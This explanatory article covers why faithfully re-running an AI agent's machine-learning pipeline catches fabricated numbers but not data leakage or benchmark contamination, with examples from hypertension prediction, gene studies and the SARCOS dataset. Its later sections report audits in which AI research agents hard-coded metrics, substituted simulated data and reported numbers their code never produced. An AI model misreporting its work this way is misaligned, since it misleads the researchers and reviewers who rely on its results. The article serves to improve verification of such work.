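# Why re-running an AI agent's pipeline repeats data leakage and benchmark contamination

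## What does re-running a pipeline check, and what are leakage and contamination?

Re-running, also called re-execution, checks a computational result by having a second party run the original code on the original data and compare the output with the reported figure. Researchers now apply it to work by AI agents, programs built around a language model that can write code, run it and write up the outcome with little human help. An agent that builds a predictive model usually delivers a written report and a repository, the folder of code, settings and results behind the report. A re-run can expose a fabricated number, one that the code never produced. Leakage and benchmark contamination, by contrast, raise a model's test score for reasons that will not hold in real use, but the code does produce the inflated score.

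### From raw table to reported score

Suppose a health service gives an agent a table with one row per patient and asks for a model that predicts who will receive a first diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure) within a year. Most columns hold inputs, also called features, such as age, laboratory results and prescriptions. One column holds the label, the answer the model must predict. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) worked on a task like this in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, using the 2013 health records of 823,627 people in Maine, 92,512 of whom developed hypertension in 2014. An agent would go through much the same steps as that human team.

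The agent cleans the table and then splits its rows into training data and test data. The learning algorithm uses the training data to work out how the inputs relate to the label. The agent sets the test data aside to stand in for patients the model has never seen. *Explainable machine learning for hypertension prevalence classification*, a 2026 study from the Chinese province of Hainan, used 70% of its participants for training and 30% for testing. The split is random, and a random seed, which is a starting number for the computer's random-number generator, makes it repeatable. Where data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they cut the table into, say, five parts, use each part once as test data and average the five scores.

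A pipeline must then fill in missing values and drop weak inputs. Ye and colleagues filled in each missing value using the records of the most similar patients. They began with 15,280 inputs, kept the 798 that passed a statistical test of association with the outcome, and ended with a model that used 169. Their algorithm fitted 500 small decision trees, whose outputs add up to a risk estimate for each person.

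The last step is to score the model. Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right, but it can mislead when the outcome is rare. In the following year's Maine records, 8.8% of people developed hypertension, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would have been about 91% accurate. Medical studies therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking yields 1. Ye and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.917 on the records from which they built the model and 0.870 on the following year's records, which covered 680,810 people. Earlier hypertension models had scored between 0.71 and 0.81. The pipeline is all the code that takes the raw table to that final score.

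### What counts as a match

A faithful re-run executes the same pipeline from scratch, on the same data and with the same settings. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI can reproduce science across disciplines, the verifier starts from scratch by deleting every generated output after an agent submits its package. It then rebuilds the workspace from the submitted files, cuts off outbound network access and runs a single script. Without the deletion, an old results file could be mistaken for new evidence. The records from this re-run document how a number was produced, but *PAPERBENCHX* cautions that they do not on their own show that the science is correct.

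The checker then has to decide whether the two numbers agree. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) treats bit-for-bit identical output as a reasonable expectation in most cases. It also accepts agreement within a range, because some computations vary harmlessly. Parallel processors, for example, can round the same sum differently from one run to the next. A re-run of the hypertension model with the same seed, software and machine should normally return exactly the same AUC. If the agent never fixed a seed, each run draws a new split, and the checker can only require a score close to the old one.

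The checker should decide before a re-run how closely its result must match the original, since a tolerance set afterwards can be widened to fit any outcome. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *RECLAIM*, which tests whether agents can reproduce 100 machine-learning papers. Before any agent starts, they choose one result per paper, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, and define what a run must achieve to count as a success. Their task is looser than a faithful re-run, because some of the agents have to retrain the model or rewrite missing code. But the match must still come from an experiment that the agent ran itself. An automated auditor traces each number to the run that produced it and gives no credit for a figure copied from the paper.

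Some re-runs can't settle whether a reported number is correct. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audits agent-written reports against their repositories and sorts the outcomes into Matched, Mismatched, Blocked and Not Reproduced. The auditors can make small repairs, such as correcting a file path, but can't change the method. In one case, an agent had reported an image-quality score of 32.24, and the auditors could reach only 30.66. They recorded the case as Blocked because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. The audit found no support for the reported score but did not show that it was false.

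### Leakage and contamination by example

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The model receives information, in training or in testing, that it would not have in real use. This usually makes the score too high, though Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* that some misuses of data lower it.

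The Maine study is an example of target leakage, in which an input reveals the answer or enters the record only after the outcome. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, found that five of the study's six top-ranked inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, including lisinopril and losartan. Ye and colleagues had excluded everyone with a hypertension diagnosis on file, but a person who takes lisinopril may still have hypertension that no doctor has entered as a diagnosis, and a model can score well by finding such people. Using the following year's records did not prevent this, because they contained the same kinds of prescription. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men*, a 2026 study, used the dispensing of blood-pressure drugs to define new hypertension, which shows how close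 these drugs are to the answer.

The critics did not recompute the Maine model without the drugs, so nobody knows how much of the 0.870 depends on them. They did make this kind of comparison when predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, and the AUC was 0.76 with mechanical ventilation among the inputs and 0.64 without it. Ventilation usually begins only after a patient has entered intensive care. Whether an input is legitimate depends on how the model will be used and when the information becomes available, and the code may not include either fact.

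Train-test overlap means that the same or closely related cases appear in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a histopathology study that split images of tissue from the same patients between the two sets. The goal was to predict gene mutations in new patients, but some of the test patients were also in the training data. Related people cause a milder version of the problem. Sasse and colleagues describe a brain-imaging dataset that includes twins and siblings, whose scans resemble each other. A random split puts some of these relatives on opposite sides, so a model can learn about a test case from its twin.

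Preprocessing leakage can also occur while the agent prepares the data, if it fits a step such as scaling, filling gaps or choosing inputs on data that include the test cases. Sasse and colleagues cite a study that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The journal retracted it because the choice of inputs was open to leakage. A screen at the conventional 5% significance level lets through about one unrelated input in twenty, which would be some 760 out of 15,280. If the screen runs on the whole table, those inputs match the label by chance in the test rows as well as the training rows, which raises the model's test score. The Hainan study avoided this by splitting its participants first and fitting every preparation step on the training part alone.

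In benchmark contamination, the leak happens before the agent writes any code. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that developers use to compare models. Language models learn from large collections of text and code, and a model is contaminated if its training included the benchmark's questions or answers, or close copies of them. *RECLAIM* faces this risk because an agent's underlying model may have learned from a paper's released code. Salunkhe and colleagues consider the risk lower for papers without released code. They add that a memorised set-up often fails on their computers anyway, because the hardware and software seldom match the original. A benchmark of plain questions and answers would lack this protection, because a contaminated model could recall the answers.

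Test-set reuse can inflate a score even when the split has no flaw. A researcher or an agent compares several models on the test set and reports the best one's score on that same set. The best of many scores is partly due to luck, so reporting it overstates the model's skill. Sasse and colleagues mention a machine-learning competition whose organisers disqualified a team for evaluating its models on the test set many times; the team withdrew its paper. Shen and colleagues count it as leakage if test data or labels influence the tuning of a model's settings or even the selection of a random seed. In principle, the remedy is more data, because each choice based on one set of cases needs other cases for an unbiased score.

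### How these terms fit Kapoor and Narayanan's eight types

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types. Three of the terms above cover six of those types.

| Type in the taxonomy | Example | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher scores the model on its own training rows | Train-test overlap, in its most complete form |
| Preprocessing on training and test data | Oversampling, which adds artificial copies of rare cases, takes place before the split | Preprocessing leakage |
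| Feature selection on training and test data | The choice of inputs draws on test rows | Preprocessing leakage |
| Duplicates | The same row appears on both sides of the split | Train-test overlap |
| Illegitimate features | Blood-pressure drugs help to predict hypertension | Target leakage |
| Temporal leakage | A forecasting model trains on later years and faces a test on earlier ones | None |
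| Non-independence | The same patient contributes images to both sides | Train-test overlap |
| Sampling bias | A study of autism leaves borderline cases out | None |

These categories overlap. Oversampling before the split, for example, is a preprocessing error that puts near-copies of training cases into the test data. Sampling bias is the most debatable entry, because dropping a study's hardest cases makes the test too easy without giving the model any forbidden information. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier authors did not call this leakage, but they include it because they see the same cause, a spurious correlation, and the same effect, an overestimate of performance.

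The taxonomy has no separate entry for benchmark contamination or test-set reuse. Reuse does break the general rule behind the first four rows, that test data must stay separate through preprocessing, modelling and evaluation. Contamination resembles duplication, except that the duplicates are in the training data of a language model that somebody else built. The omission makes sense because the taxonomy covers scientific claims that rest on a model's performance, not modelling contests or research on machine-learning methods.

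### Two meanings of "reproducible"

Much of the confusion about re-runs comes from vocabulary. The National Academies define reproducibility, which they also call "computational reproducibility", as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. They define replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question, each with its own data. Other bodies have swapped the two terms. When the Association for Computing Machinery introduced badges for articles in 2016, it used "replicability" for work with the original author's materials and "reproducibility" for work with entirely new ones.

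The committee acknowledged in a footnote that its definition leaves room for error, since re-running source code that contains a mistake will give results that are "consistent but still incorrect". It saw the value of shared code in letting other people read it and find the mistake.

Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, under which a finding is reproducible only if the code and data are available and the researchers analysed the data correctly. The preprint of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), rejects the looser standard because even a finding that rests on a bug would meet it. A result that has leakage but re-runs perfectly is therefore reproducible under the National Academies' definition but not under theirs. They found such results in published papers on predicting civil wars.

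Under Kapoor and Narayanan's usage, someone has to judge whether an analysis was correct, because comparing two numbers cannot settle it. They rely on the consensus in textbooks where there is one and on their own arguments where there is not. A failure by their standard means that the evidence falls short of what the field accepts, or that the claim holds in narrower circumstances than stated. It does not prove the claim false.

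### How common leakage is in published science

The best-known figures come from Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of reviews in which researchers documented errors in their own fields. The survey's totals have changed with each version.

| Version | Reviews | Fields | Affected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, July 2022 | 20 | 17 | 329 |
| Journal article, August 2023 | 22 | 17 | 294 |
| Web list, May 2024 | 41 | 30 | 648 |

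The number of papers fell between the preprint and the journal article although the number of reviews rose, probably because papers in two of the reviews were counted more strictly. The preprint listed all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer-security review as affected. The web list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives 16 and 22 for the same reviews. The difference of 54 papers is more than enough to explain the drop if the journal article already used the lower figures. The jump to 648 also calls for caution because 156 of those papers, almost a quarter, come from a single review of research on law.

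Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound. Each field has its own names for these errors, so they did not search systematically, and most of the reviewers had read only the text of the papers, not the code. The totals show that leakage occurs in many sciences, but for the same reasons they cannot be used to estimate what share of all papers it affects.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of leakage for one area of medicine. It examined 100 prediction studies based on a public database of hospital records, starting with the most cited. Of these, 92 predicted an event within the same hospital stay, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalises only after discharge. The researchers also trained models to predict death in hospital from such codes alone. The models reached AUCs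 of about 0.97 on patients absent from the training data, partly because of codes such as "brain death". The database's own documentation warns against this use of the codes. The 40.2% applies to studies of that database, and the researchers had no direct evidence about private hospital data.

*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a more recent systematic review in medicine (October 2026), raises the same concerns: inputs that encode the outcome, information from after the moment of prediction, preprocessing before the split, and repeated observations of one person on both sides of the split. All these surveys look at science in general, not AI agents in particular. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, counts leakage among the problems that an auditor of agents must catch, and notes that releasing code and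 data does not by itself expose leakage.

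## Why does a faithful re-run return the same inflated score?

A faithful re-run returns the same inflated score because it repeats the calculation on the same data, mistakes included. Simple algebra makes this exact and helps show which changes to a re-run would affect the score.

### Splitting the error in two

Let *r* be the number that an agent reports, *S* the score that its pipeline computes from its data, code and seed, and *θ* (theta) the model's performance on the cases that the claim is about. For the hypertension model, those cases would be the patients whom the health service sees next year. The error in the report is *r* − *θ*, and it has two parts:

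*r* − *θ* = (*r* − *S*) + (*S* − *θ*)

The reporting gap, *r* − *S*, is the difference between the score the agent reported and the score its code produces. The validity gap, *S* − *θ*, is the difference between the score its code produces and the score the model will get in use. If an agent reports an AUC of 0.90, its code yields 0.86, and the model would reach only 0.70 on next year's patients, the total error of 0.20 consists of a reporting gap of 0.04 and a validity gap of 0.16.

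A re-run computes *S* again and compares it with *r*, so it measures the reporting gap, *r* − *S*. Since *θ* does not appear in that difference, even a perfect match puts no limit on the validity gap. The two gaps can also cancel. If the same agent had invented an AUC of 0.70, the number would have matched the true value by chance, but a re-run would still have exposed it as fabricated.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Evaluating Statistical Models*, a set of lecture notes, similarly distinguishes summaries from predictions. A summary of the training data, such as the slope of the best-fitting line, needs only correct arithmetic, but it "asserts nothing about the rest of the world". A prediction also needs assumptions. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, lists those behind a test score: the training and test data must be independent draws from one distribution, and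 that distribution must match the one the model will face in use. Leakage violates these assumptions but doesn't affect the arithmetic, so it widens the validity gap and leaves the reporting gap at zero.

How much of the validity gap survives a re-run depends on what the re-run holds fixed. The score is a function *S*(*D*, *c*, *s*) of the data *D*, the code *c* and the seed *s*. A faithful re-run keeps all three the same, so it repeats the whole gap *S* − *θ*, including any luck in which cases landed in the test set. An altered re-run with a new seed shows how much the score depends on the split, and averaging over many seeds reduces that dependence. But the average still includes whatever *D* and *c* contribute to the gap. A leak in the data or the code can survive a change to either of the other two inputs.

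### A simulation with nothing to learn

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, second edition, 2009), a standard textbook, gives an example in which *θ* is known in advance. The blog post *wrong cv* (shiina18, 2019) quotes the passage at length and adds a Python version.

The data consist of 50 cases in two classes of 25. Each case has 5,000 inputs, all of them random numbers with no relation to the class labels. No model can beat guessing on new cases, so the true error rate is 50%. The flawed pipeline has two steps:

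1. Over all 50 cases, compute each input's correlation with the labels and keep the 100 inputs with the highest.
2. Cross-validate a one-nearest-neighbour classifier on those 100 inputs. This classifier gives each test case the label of the most similar training case.

Over 50 simulated datasets, the estimated error averaged 3%. The reporting gap is zero because the pipeline does compute 3%. The validity gap is 47 percentage points.

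The first step is a case of preprocessing leakage. With 50 cases, the sample correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. Among 5,000 unrelated inputs, the top 100 will have correlations above roughly 0.29 by chance. These chance correlations also appear in the cases that the pipeline later holds out. The book reports a check on ten of the 50 cases, drawn at random as in five-fold cross-validation. In those ten, the correlations between the chosen inputs and the labels averaged about 0.28, when they should have averaged zero.

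Small correlations add up over 100 inputs. By a rough calculation, the average squared distance between two cases is about a quarter larger when they belong to opposite classes than when they belong to the same class. A test case's nearest neighbour is therefore usually in its own class, so the classifier labels the test case correctly. The same correlations would not help to classify a 51st case that was not used to choose the inputs.

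Re-running the pipeline with the same seed gives the same folds and so exactly the same figure. A new seed on the same data changes only the folds. The pipeline still picks the same 100 inputs, because ranking correlations involves no randomness. The ten cases in each new held-out fold have already helped to choose those inputs, so the error estimate stays around 3%, or one or two errors in 50 cases.

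In the simulation, a new seed can also generate new data, but that does not correct the error estimate. The book's 3% is already an average over 50 separate datasets. A programmer who posts as devmacrile wrote another version in R and listed the result for each of 50 datasets. The estimates ran from 3.5% to 18.5%, with an average of 8.7%, and all were far below the true error rate. The average is higher than the book's because the code trains on one fold and tests on the other four, so each model learns from ten cases instead of 40.

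To get the right answer, the pipeline must choose the inputs again within each fold, using only that fold's training cases. The chosen inputs still correlate with the labels in those 40 cases, but in the 10 held-out cases the correlation averages zero. In two runs of this corrected version, shiina18 obtained errors of 52.8% and 53.0%. An error slightly above 50% is expected because, for any held-out case, 25 of the other 49 have the opposite label.

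| What the re-run changes | What it keeps | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Data, chosen inputs, folds | The same figure exactly |
| The folds, after the selection | Data, chosen inputs | About 3% |
| The seed, with new simulated data | The order of the steps | About 3% on average |
| The place of the selection, now inside each fold | Data | About 50% |

The textbook's one exception to its rule is that inputs can first be screened on all the cases if the screening ignores the labels, such as by keeping the 1,000 inputs that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this exception, which it describes as a common belief among leading statisticians. The dispute does not affect the simulation, because the selection there uses the labels directly.

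### The same bias in cancer research

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) documented the same bias in real studies seven years before that edition of the textbook. Researchers were using measurements of thousands of genes to tell tumours from normal tissue, or one type of leukaemia from another. Several teams had reported almost perfect accuracy from two or three genes.

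A team led by Xiong chose genes using all the samples in each of two datasets. The first had 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them tumours, with measurements of 2,000 genes, and the second had 72 leukaemia samples with measurements of 7,129 genes. The team then estimated the error by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each sample in turn serves as the only test case, and got 6.5% for the colon data and 0% for the leukaemia data. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again inside each fold, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%.

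Xiong's team had also split the samples at random 200 times, each time training on one part and testing on the other. With 95% of the samples in training, the average error for three genes was 10.7% for colon tissue and again 0% for leukaemia. The repeated splits could not correct the estimate, because the team had chosen the genes before making any of them.

Ambroise and McLachlan then tested a more powerful classifier on colon samples that hadn't been used to choose genes. They split the 62 samples in half 50 times, each time selecting genes in one half and scoring the model on the other. The average error was at least 17.5% for every number of genes they tried. Some of that error came from training each model on only 31 samples. But training set size doesn't explain the uncorrected error estimate, which came close to zero even when they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to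 predict.

*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* points out that once a pipeline has used every case to choose its genes, no independent data remain for estimating the error. A re-run uses the same cases, so it cannot restore that independence.

### Repeatability and bias

In instrument calibration, repeatability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and bias is how far their average lies from the true value. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high will show 72 kg for a 70 kg person every morning. Its repeatability is excellent, so weighing again would make the owner more confident in the wrong weight without correcting the bias.

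A re-run tests whether a score is repeatable, and even without leakage, a score can be far more repeatable than accurate. Fox and Monette (2026), in *cv*, describe cross-validation software that saves each random seed. In one of their examples, a simple curve predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars from their horsepower. Two seeds gave mean squared errors (the average of the squared differences between prediction and truth) of 19.41 and 19.35. The 95% confidence interval for the error was 15.9 to 22.9, which is over a hundred times wider than the difference between the two runs. A checker who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the error is known to within 1%.

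The inflation from a leak has no fixed size, unlike the error of a scale that always reads 2 kg too high, which its owner can measure once and subtract from then on. Choosing inputs too early added 47 points to the score in the simulation and about 5 points in the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate. Ambroise and McLachlan found that the bias in one colon analysis almost vanished when they removed six samples with doubtful labels, because any method could easily classify the remaining samples. A checker who finds a flawed step therefore still has to recompute the score to learn how much the flaw changed it.

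### How far should a match change anyone's mind?

A match is still evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. This example uses made-up but plausible figures. Of all the results that agents report, 10% are fabricated, 20% come from leaking pipelines and 70% are sound. A fabricated result has a 2% chance of matching the re-run by luck, and the others always match. Each group's share of the matches is its starting share times its chance of a match, divided by the sum of those products for all three groups, which is 90.2%.

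| Kind of result | Share before | Chance of a match | Product | Share after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Leaking | 20% | 100% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Sound | 70% | 100% | 70.0% | 77.6% |

The matching re-run is useful because it lowers the probability of fabrication from 10% to about 0.2% and raises the probability that the result is sound by almost eight percentage points. But the probability of leakage also rises slightly, from 20% to 22.2%, because the match rules out nearly all fabricated results while leaving the ratio of leaking to sound results at two to seven.

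The 2% pass rate for fabricated numbers hardly affects this conclusion. If the checker accepted such a wide range that 30% of them passed, the share of leaking results after a match would be 21.5%, compared with 22.2% if none passed. Further faithful re-runs add no information, because a deterministic pipeline that matched once will match every time.

The assumption that leaking and sound results match equally often is more doubtful. Leaking results may match less often, because careless work can produce both leaks and code that fails to run. If 80% of leaking results and 95% of sound ones matched, a match would lower the chance of leakage slightly, to 19.3%. But leaking results could also match more often, because leaks push scores towards the ceiling, where they vary less from run to run when nobody has fixed the seed. If 98% of leaking results and 90% of sound ones matched, a match would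 raise the chance of leakage to 23.7%. In either case, a match changes the chance of leakage by a few percentage points, far too little to settle whether a score is inflated.

### Does it help to rewrite the code?

A more demanding check is to write a new pipeline from the description of the method, without using the agent's code. In the notation above, this replaces *c* and keeps *D*. It catches many ordinary bugs, since two programmers are unlikely to make the same typing mistake. But the flaw is often in the method itself. If the description is to choose the 100 best-correlated inputs and then cross-validate, anyone who follows it will reproduce the leak.

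The cancer studies show this with published results. Before correcting the estimates of Xiong's team, Ambroise and McLachlan ran their own version of the uncorrected analysis, and their error rates agreed with the original figures. If they had stopped there, they would have independently reproduced two misleading numbers.

The rewrites of the textbook simulation behaved the same way. Using the flawed method, shiina18 got an error rate of 1.8% when ranking inputs by the size of their correlation regardless of sign, and 3.3% when ranking by the highest positive correlation. devmacrile got the 8.7% mentioned above and noticed that it differed from the book's 3%, but wasn't sure whose mistake it was. The discrepancy came from a side issue, swapped training and test folds. The leak lowered the error rate by more than 40 points but caused no discrepancy, because both programs contained it.

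A rewrite does expose a leak when it handles the flawed step differently, even by accident. DataRobot's *Running Code and Failing Models* (2021), a post on the software company's blog, describes an attempt to rebuild a model that predicts the auction prices of bulldozers and other heavy equipment. The model came from a popular deep learning textbook by Jeremy Howard and Sylvain Gugger. The book's code was meant to train on sales before November 2011 and test on later ones, but an error in the date condition let some later sales into the training data. The blogger's version split the dates correctly and could not match the book's score, so the blogger read the book's code closely and found the error. Once the blogger fixed it, the book's scores dropped and the two versions agreed. Howard agreed to add a note to the course materials.

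In this case the lower score was correct, although a checker might easily have blamed the new code for it. Software can make such departures more likely by building in the correct procedure. DataRobot's product requires a valid date for any split by time, which the company presents as a reason to buy it. Fox and Monette's free package can repeat both the choice of inputs and the fitting inside every fold.

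### A flaw in the data file: the SARCOS robot arm

Rewriting the training code won't fix a leak that is already in the data files everyone downloads. The best-documented example is SARCOS, a dataset named after a robot arm with seven joints. Each row gives the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint at one moment, for a total of 21 inputs. The task is to predict the seven torques, or turning forces, that the motors must produce. The official release has a training file of 44,484 rows and a test file of 4,449.

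DataRobot's blogger, whom the dataset repository OpenML names as Rajiv Shah, trained models on part of the training file and scored them on the rest of that file and on the official test file. The two scores should have been similar but differed widely. Shah compared the files and found that 4,445 of the 4,449 test rows also appeared in the training file. A model that memorised its training data would therefore make almost no errors on the test. Shah reported a mean squared error of 2.38 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 0.038 for a deep neural network, and judged that the network had memorised the rows.

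Other sources confirm the overlap. OpenML states that the test file "contains almost exclusively duplicates from the training data" and leaves it out of its own copy of the dataset. It also records that the robot took 100 readings a second for 7.5 minutes. At that rate, the training file alone would take about 7.5 minutes to record and both files together would take more than eight, which is consistent with the test rows being copies.

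*Trace-Norm Geometry of Composed Multitask Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper that uses SARCOS as an application, confirms the overlap. Its experiments draw small training sets from the official training file. Between 2 and 11 rows also appeared in the test file for sets of 64, and between 19 and 34 for sets of 256. If about a tenth of the training file recurs in the test file, as Shah reports, the expected counts are about 6 and 26.

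This study set aside 1,024 rows for scaling the data, kept them out of all later training and repeated everything with five seeds. These precautions could not remove an overlap between the two official files, and the paper warns that its error ranges take the test file as given. The overlap probably did little harm here, since 34 rows correspond to less than 1% of the test. Training on the whole file would have included nearly all of it.

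New programs kept using the same two files. Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Neural Trees*, combined neural networks with decision trees and reported the lowest error of any method on SARCOS. According to DataRobot, Arulkumaran later acknowledged the problem with the data. In April 2026, five years after the blog post, *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* reported results for a new method on a dataset of 44,484 training and 4,449 test rows. The new method's mean squared error was 1.429, compared with 1.226 for a group of eight adaptive neural trees. These errors are much too large for pure memorisation, so the scores may not be badly inflated, but they do not measure how well either method handles unseen rows.

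The paper also attributes the higher errors of deeper networks to overfitting, or learning the training rows too closely. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a test file that repeats the training rows, because overfitting would lower the error on those rows.

Discarding the test file and re-splitting the training file removes the overlap between the official files, but the new split may not be independent. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) shuffles the 44,484 rows and assigns a third to training and a sixth to testing. Successive readings are a hundredth of a second apart, so the arm barely moves between them. With this split, each test row has about a 56% chance of having the reading just before or just after it in the training set.

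The paper's defence of the shuffle is that the torques depend only on the arm's current state, not on its past path. Even if they do, neighbouring readings are not independent, because the arm's positions and velocities change smoothly. Whether this matters depends on *θ*. Near-identical neighbours are a fair test of a claim about the movements already in the recording, but the score is likely to be too good for a claim about movements the arm has never made.

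### How common are flawed data files?

SARCOS is an extreme case, but researchers have found the same fault in other shared datasets. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) examined the AICrowd Mapping Challenge, a benchmark of images for map-making. Of its 60,697 official test images, 56,608 (93%) were also in the training data. Several published methods, each with its own code, had learned the same training images so closely that they reproduced mistakes in the human annotations.

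A fault of this kind can also pass from one dataset to another. *MMATR-X* (2026), a study of radar and optical satellite images, found 160 images shared between its training collection and a test set that other researchers had compiled. Both collections included images from an older aircraft dataset and kept its official split, but that dataset already had duplicates on both sides of the split. Removing the shared images from the test lowered the score by only 0.1 points.

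The widest audit so far, *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), covers the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for classifying time series, such as sensor readings. It found that in 41 of the datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of those 41, the test set contains exact copies of training series. These copies make up 37% of the test set in the worst case the paper mentions, a dataset of power consumption. Retraining one standard classifier without the duplicates showed that they had inflated its accuracy on several datasets.

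The other 24 have recordings from shared sources, such as the same person, and whether the test is valid depends on what the model is claimed to do. A model meant to recognise actions by people outside its training data needs a test on new people, while a model meant to identify known people needs new recordings of those same people. For another 65 datasets, more than half the archive, the published files lack the information needed to check whether sources are shared, so someone who rewrites the code cannot tell from the files whether the official split keeps related cases apart.

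## Which errors does a re-run catch in research written by AI agents?

A re-run measures the reporting gap, which is the difference between the number in an agent's report and the number its code produces. This gap is often large in papers written by agents. Re-runs expose results that no code produced and results whose code is missing. They also expose real numbers attached to the wrong experiment, but only if the checker compares each claim in the report with the re-run's output. They miss most errors in the calculation itself, including ordinary bugs.

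### A clean re-run, step by step

*PAPERBENCHX*, which asks agents to reproduce a key result from each of 93 published papers in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry, re-runs every submission from scratch in four steps:

1. Delete the old outputs. If an agent wrote a results file by hand, or kept one from an abandoned version of the code, the number can return only if the code produces it.
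2. Rebuild the environment from the submitted package alone. If code is missing, the script fails when it calls a file that existed only in the agent's old workspace.
3. Run the script within fixed limits on time and memory, and log whether it finished.
4. Lock the new outputs against changes and check each claimed number against them. A number earns credit only if the outputs include both the raw data and the analysis that derives the number from them. The agent's written report can point to this evidence but cannot replace it.

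Two of the benchmark's results illustrate its warning that the records of a re-run do not "by themselves establish" that the science is correct. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, received full marks for executing a simulation of an optical coupler but 41.9% for validating the scientific result. In an antenna simulation, the same model defined a critical length and never used it in the design. The graders could recognise these failures because experts had prepared reference results for a published finding. When an agent reports a new finding, no such reference exists, and a checker may see only that the re-run's numbers match the original ones.

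### Numbers typed into the code

A re-run won't reproduce a number that was typed only into the report, but it will reproduce one that was typed into the code. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a conference submission that reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal of a task. The evaluation script actually produced this figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. With a fixed seed, a re-run would return the same figure, even though it wasn't based on any attempts.

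To catch a hard-coded metric, the checker has to trace the number back to a measurement. The *PAPERBENCHX* rule about raw data does this, because a typed-in average has no individual results behind it. Salunkhe and colleagues score a run zero if its target number is a hard-coded constant. Their automated auditor reads the logs and, if those leave doubt, recomputes the metric from the saved outputs, without ever re-running the experiment. Three people graded 396 of the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them on which runs had succeeded at an F1 of 0.82. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

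Simple software can do part of this search. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents checks that scan an agent's scripts, without running them, for fixed lists of scores, printed constants, and random data substituted when a real file is missing. A companion check flags decimals in the report that appear in no log. The checks flagged 25 table values across three of seven showcase papers from an AI system called AI-Researcher. Flagged values need a closer look, but a flag doesn't prove that they were invented. In a test on 16 projects, the checks blocked two of the nine sound ones, including one whose reported interval was correctly calculated from logged counts.

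The same test included a bug that neither a re-run nor these checks could find. A script divided the errors within each segment of a dataset by the size of the whole dataset, which made every root mean squared error in the report wrong. The script finished normally and would give the same wrong figures if run again. Of three language models that audited the project files, two found the bug every time and one missed it in all six attempts.

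### How common is fabrication?

Chen and colleagues built a tool that extracts the numerical results and figure labels from an AI-written paper and treats each as a claim. A coding agent checks each claim against the paper's code and logs, runs the code when reading is not enough to decide, and gives a verdict. They applied the tool to 6,978 claims from 144 papers.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Meaning |
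|---|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% | The code, the logs or a new run support the claim |
| Unverifiable | 28.8% | The code is missing or the evidence is insufficient |
| Experiment fabrication | 16.8% | The code does not carry out the procedure in the paper |
| Result fabrication | 3.0% | The number differs from what the code produced |
| Data fabrication | 1.4% | The code uses different data from those in the paper |

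The three kinds of fabrication make up 21.2% of claims, but only a minority of these are numbers that the pipeline never produced. The tool also reports a fabrication when a paper describes real data but the code generates artificial data, even if the paper copies the code's output correctly.

Comparing an old number with a new one directly exposes only result fabrication, which accounts for 206 claims (3.0%). Most of these claims contradicted logs already in the agent's own repository, so the tool could often detect them without running anything. The true share of result fabrication may be higher, because a claim with several faults received only one label, with priority given to data faults, then experiment faults, then result faults. Even so, hard-coded or simulated values replaced part of the experiment in about 520 claims, more than twice the number of result fabrications. A checker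 who re-ran the code without reading it could miss many of these substitutions.

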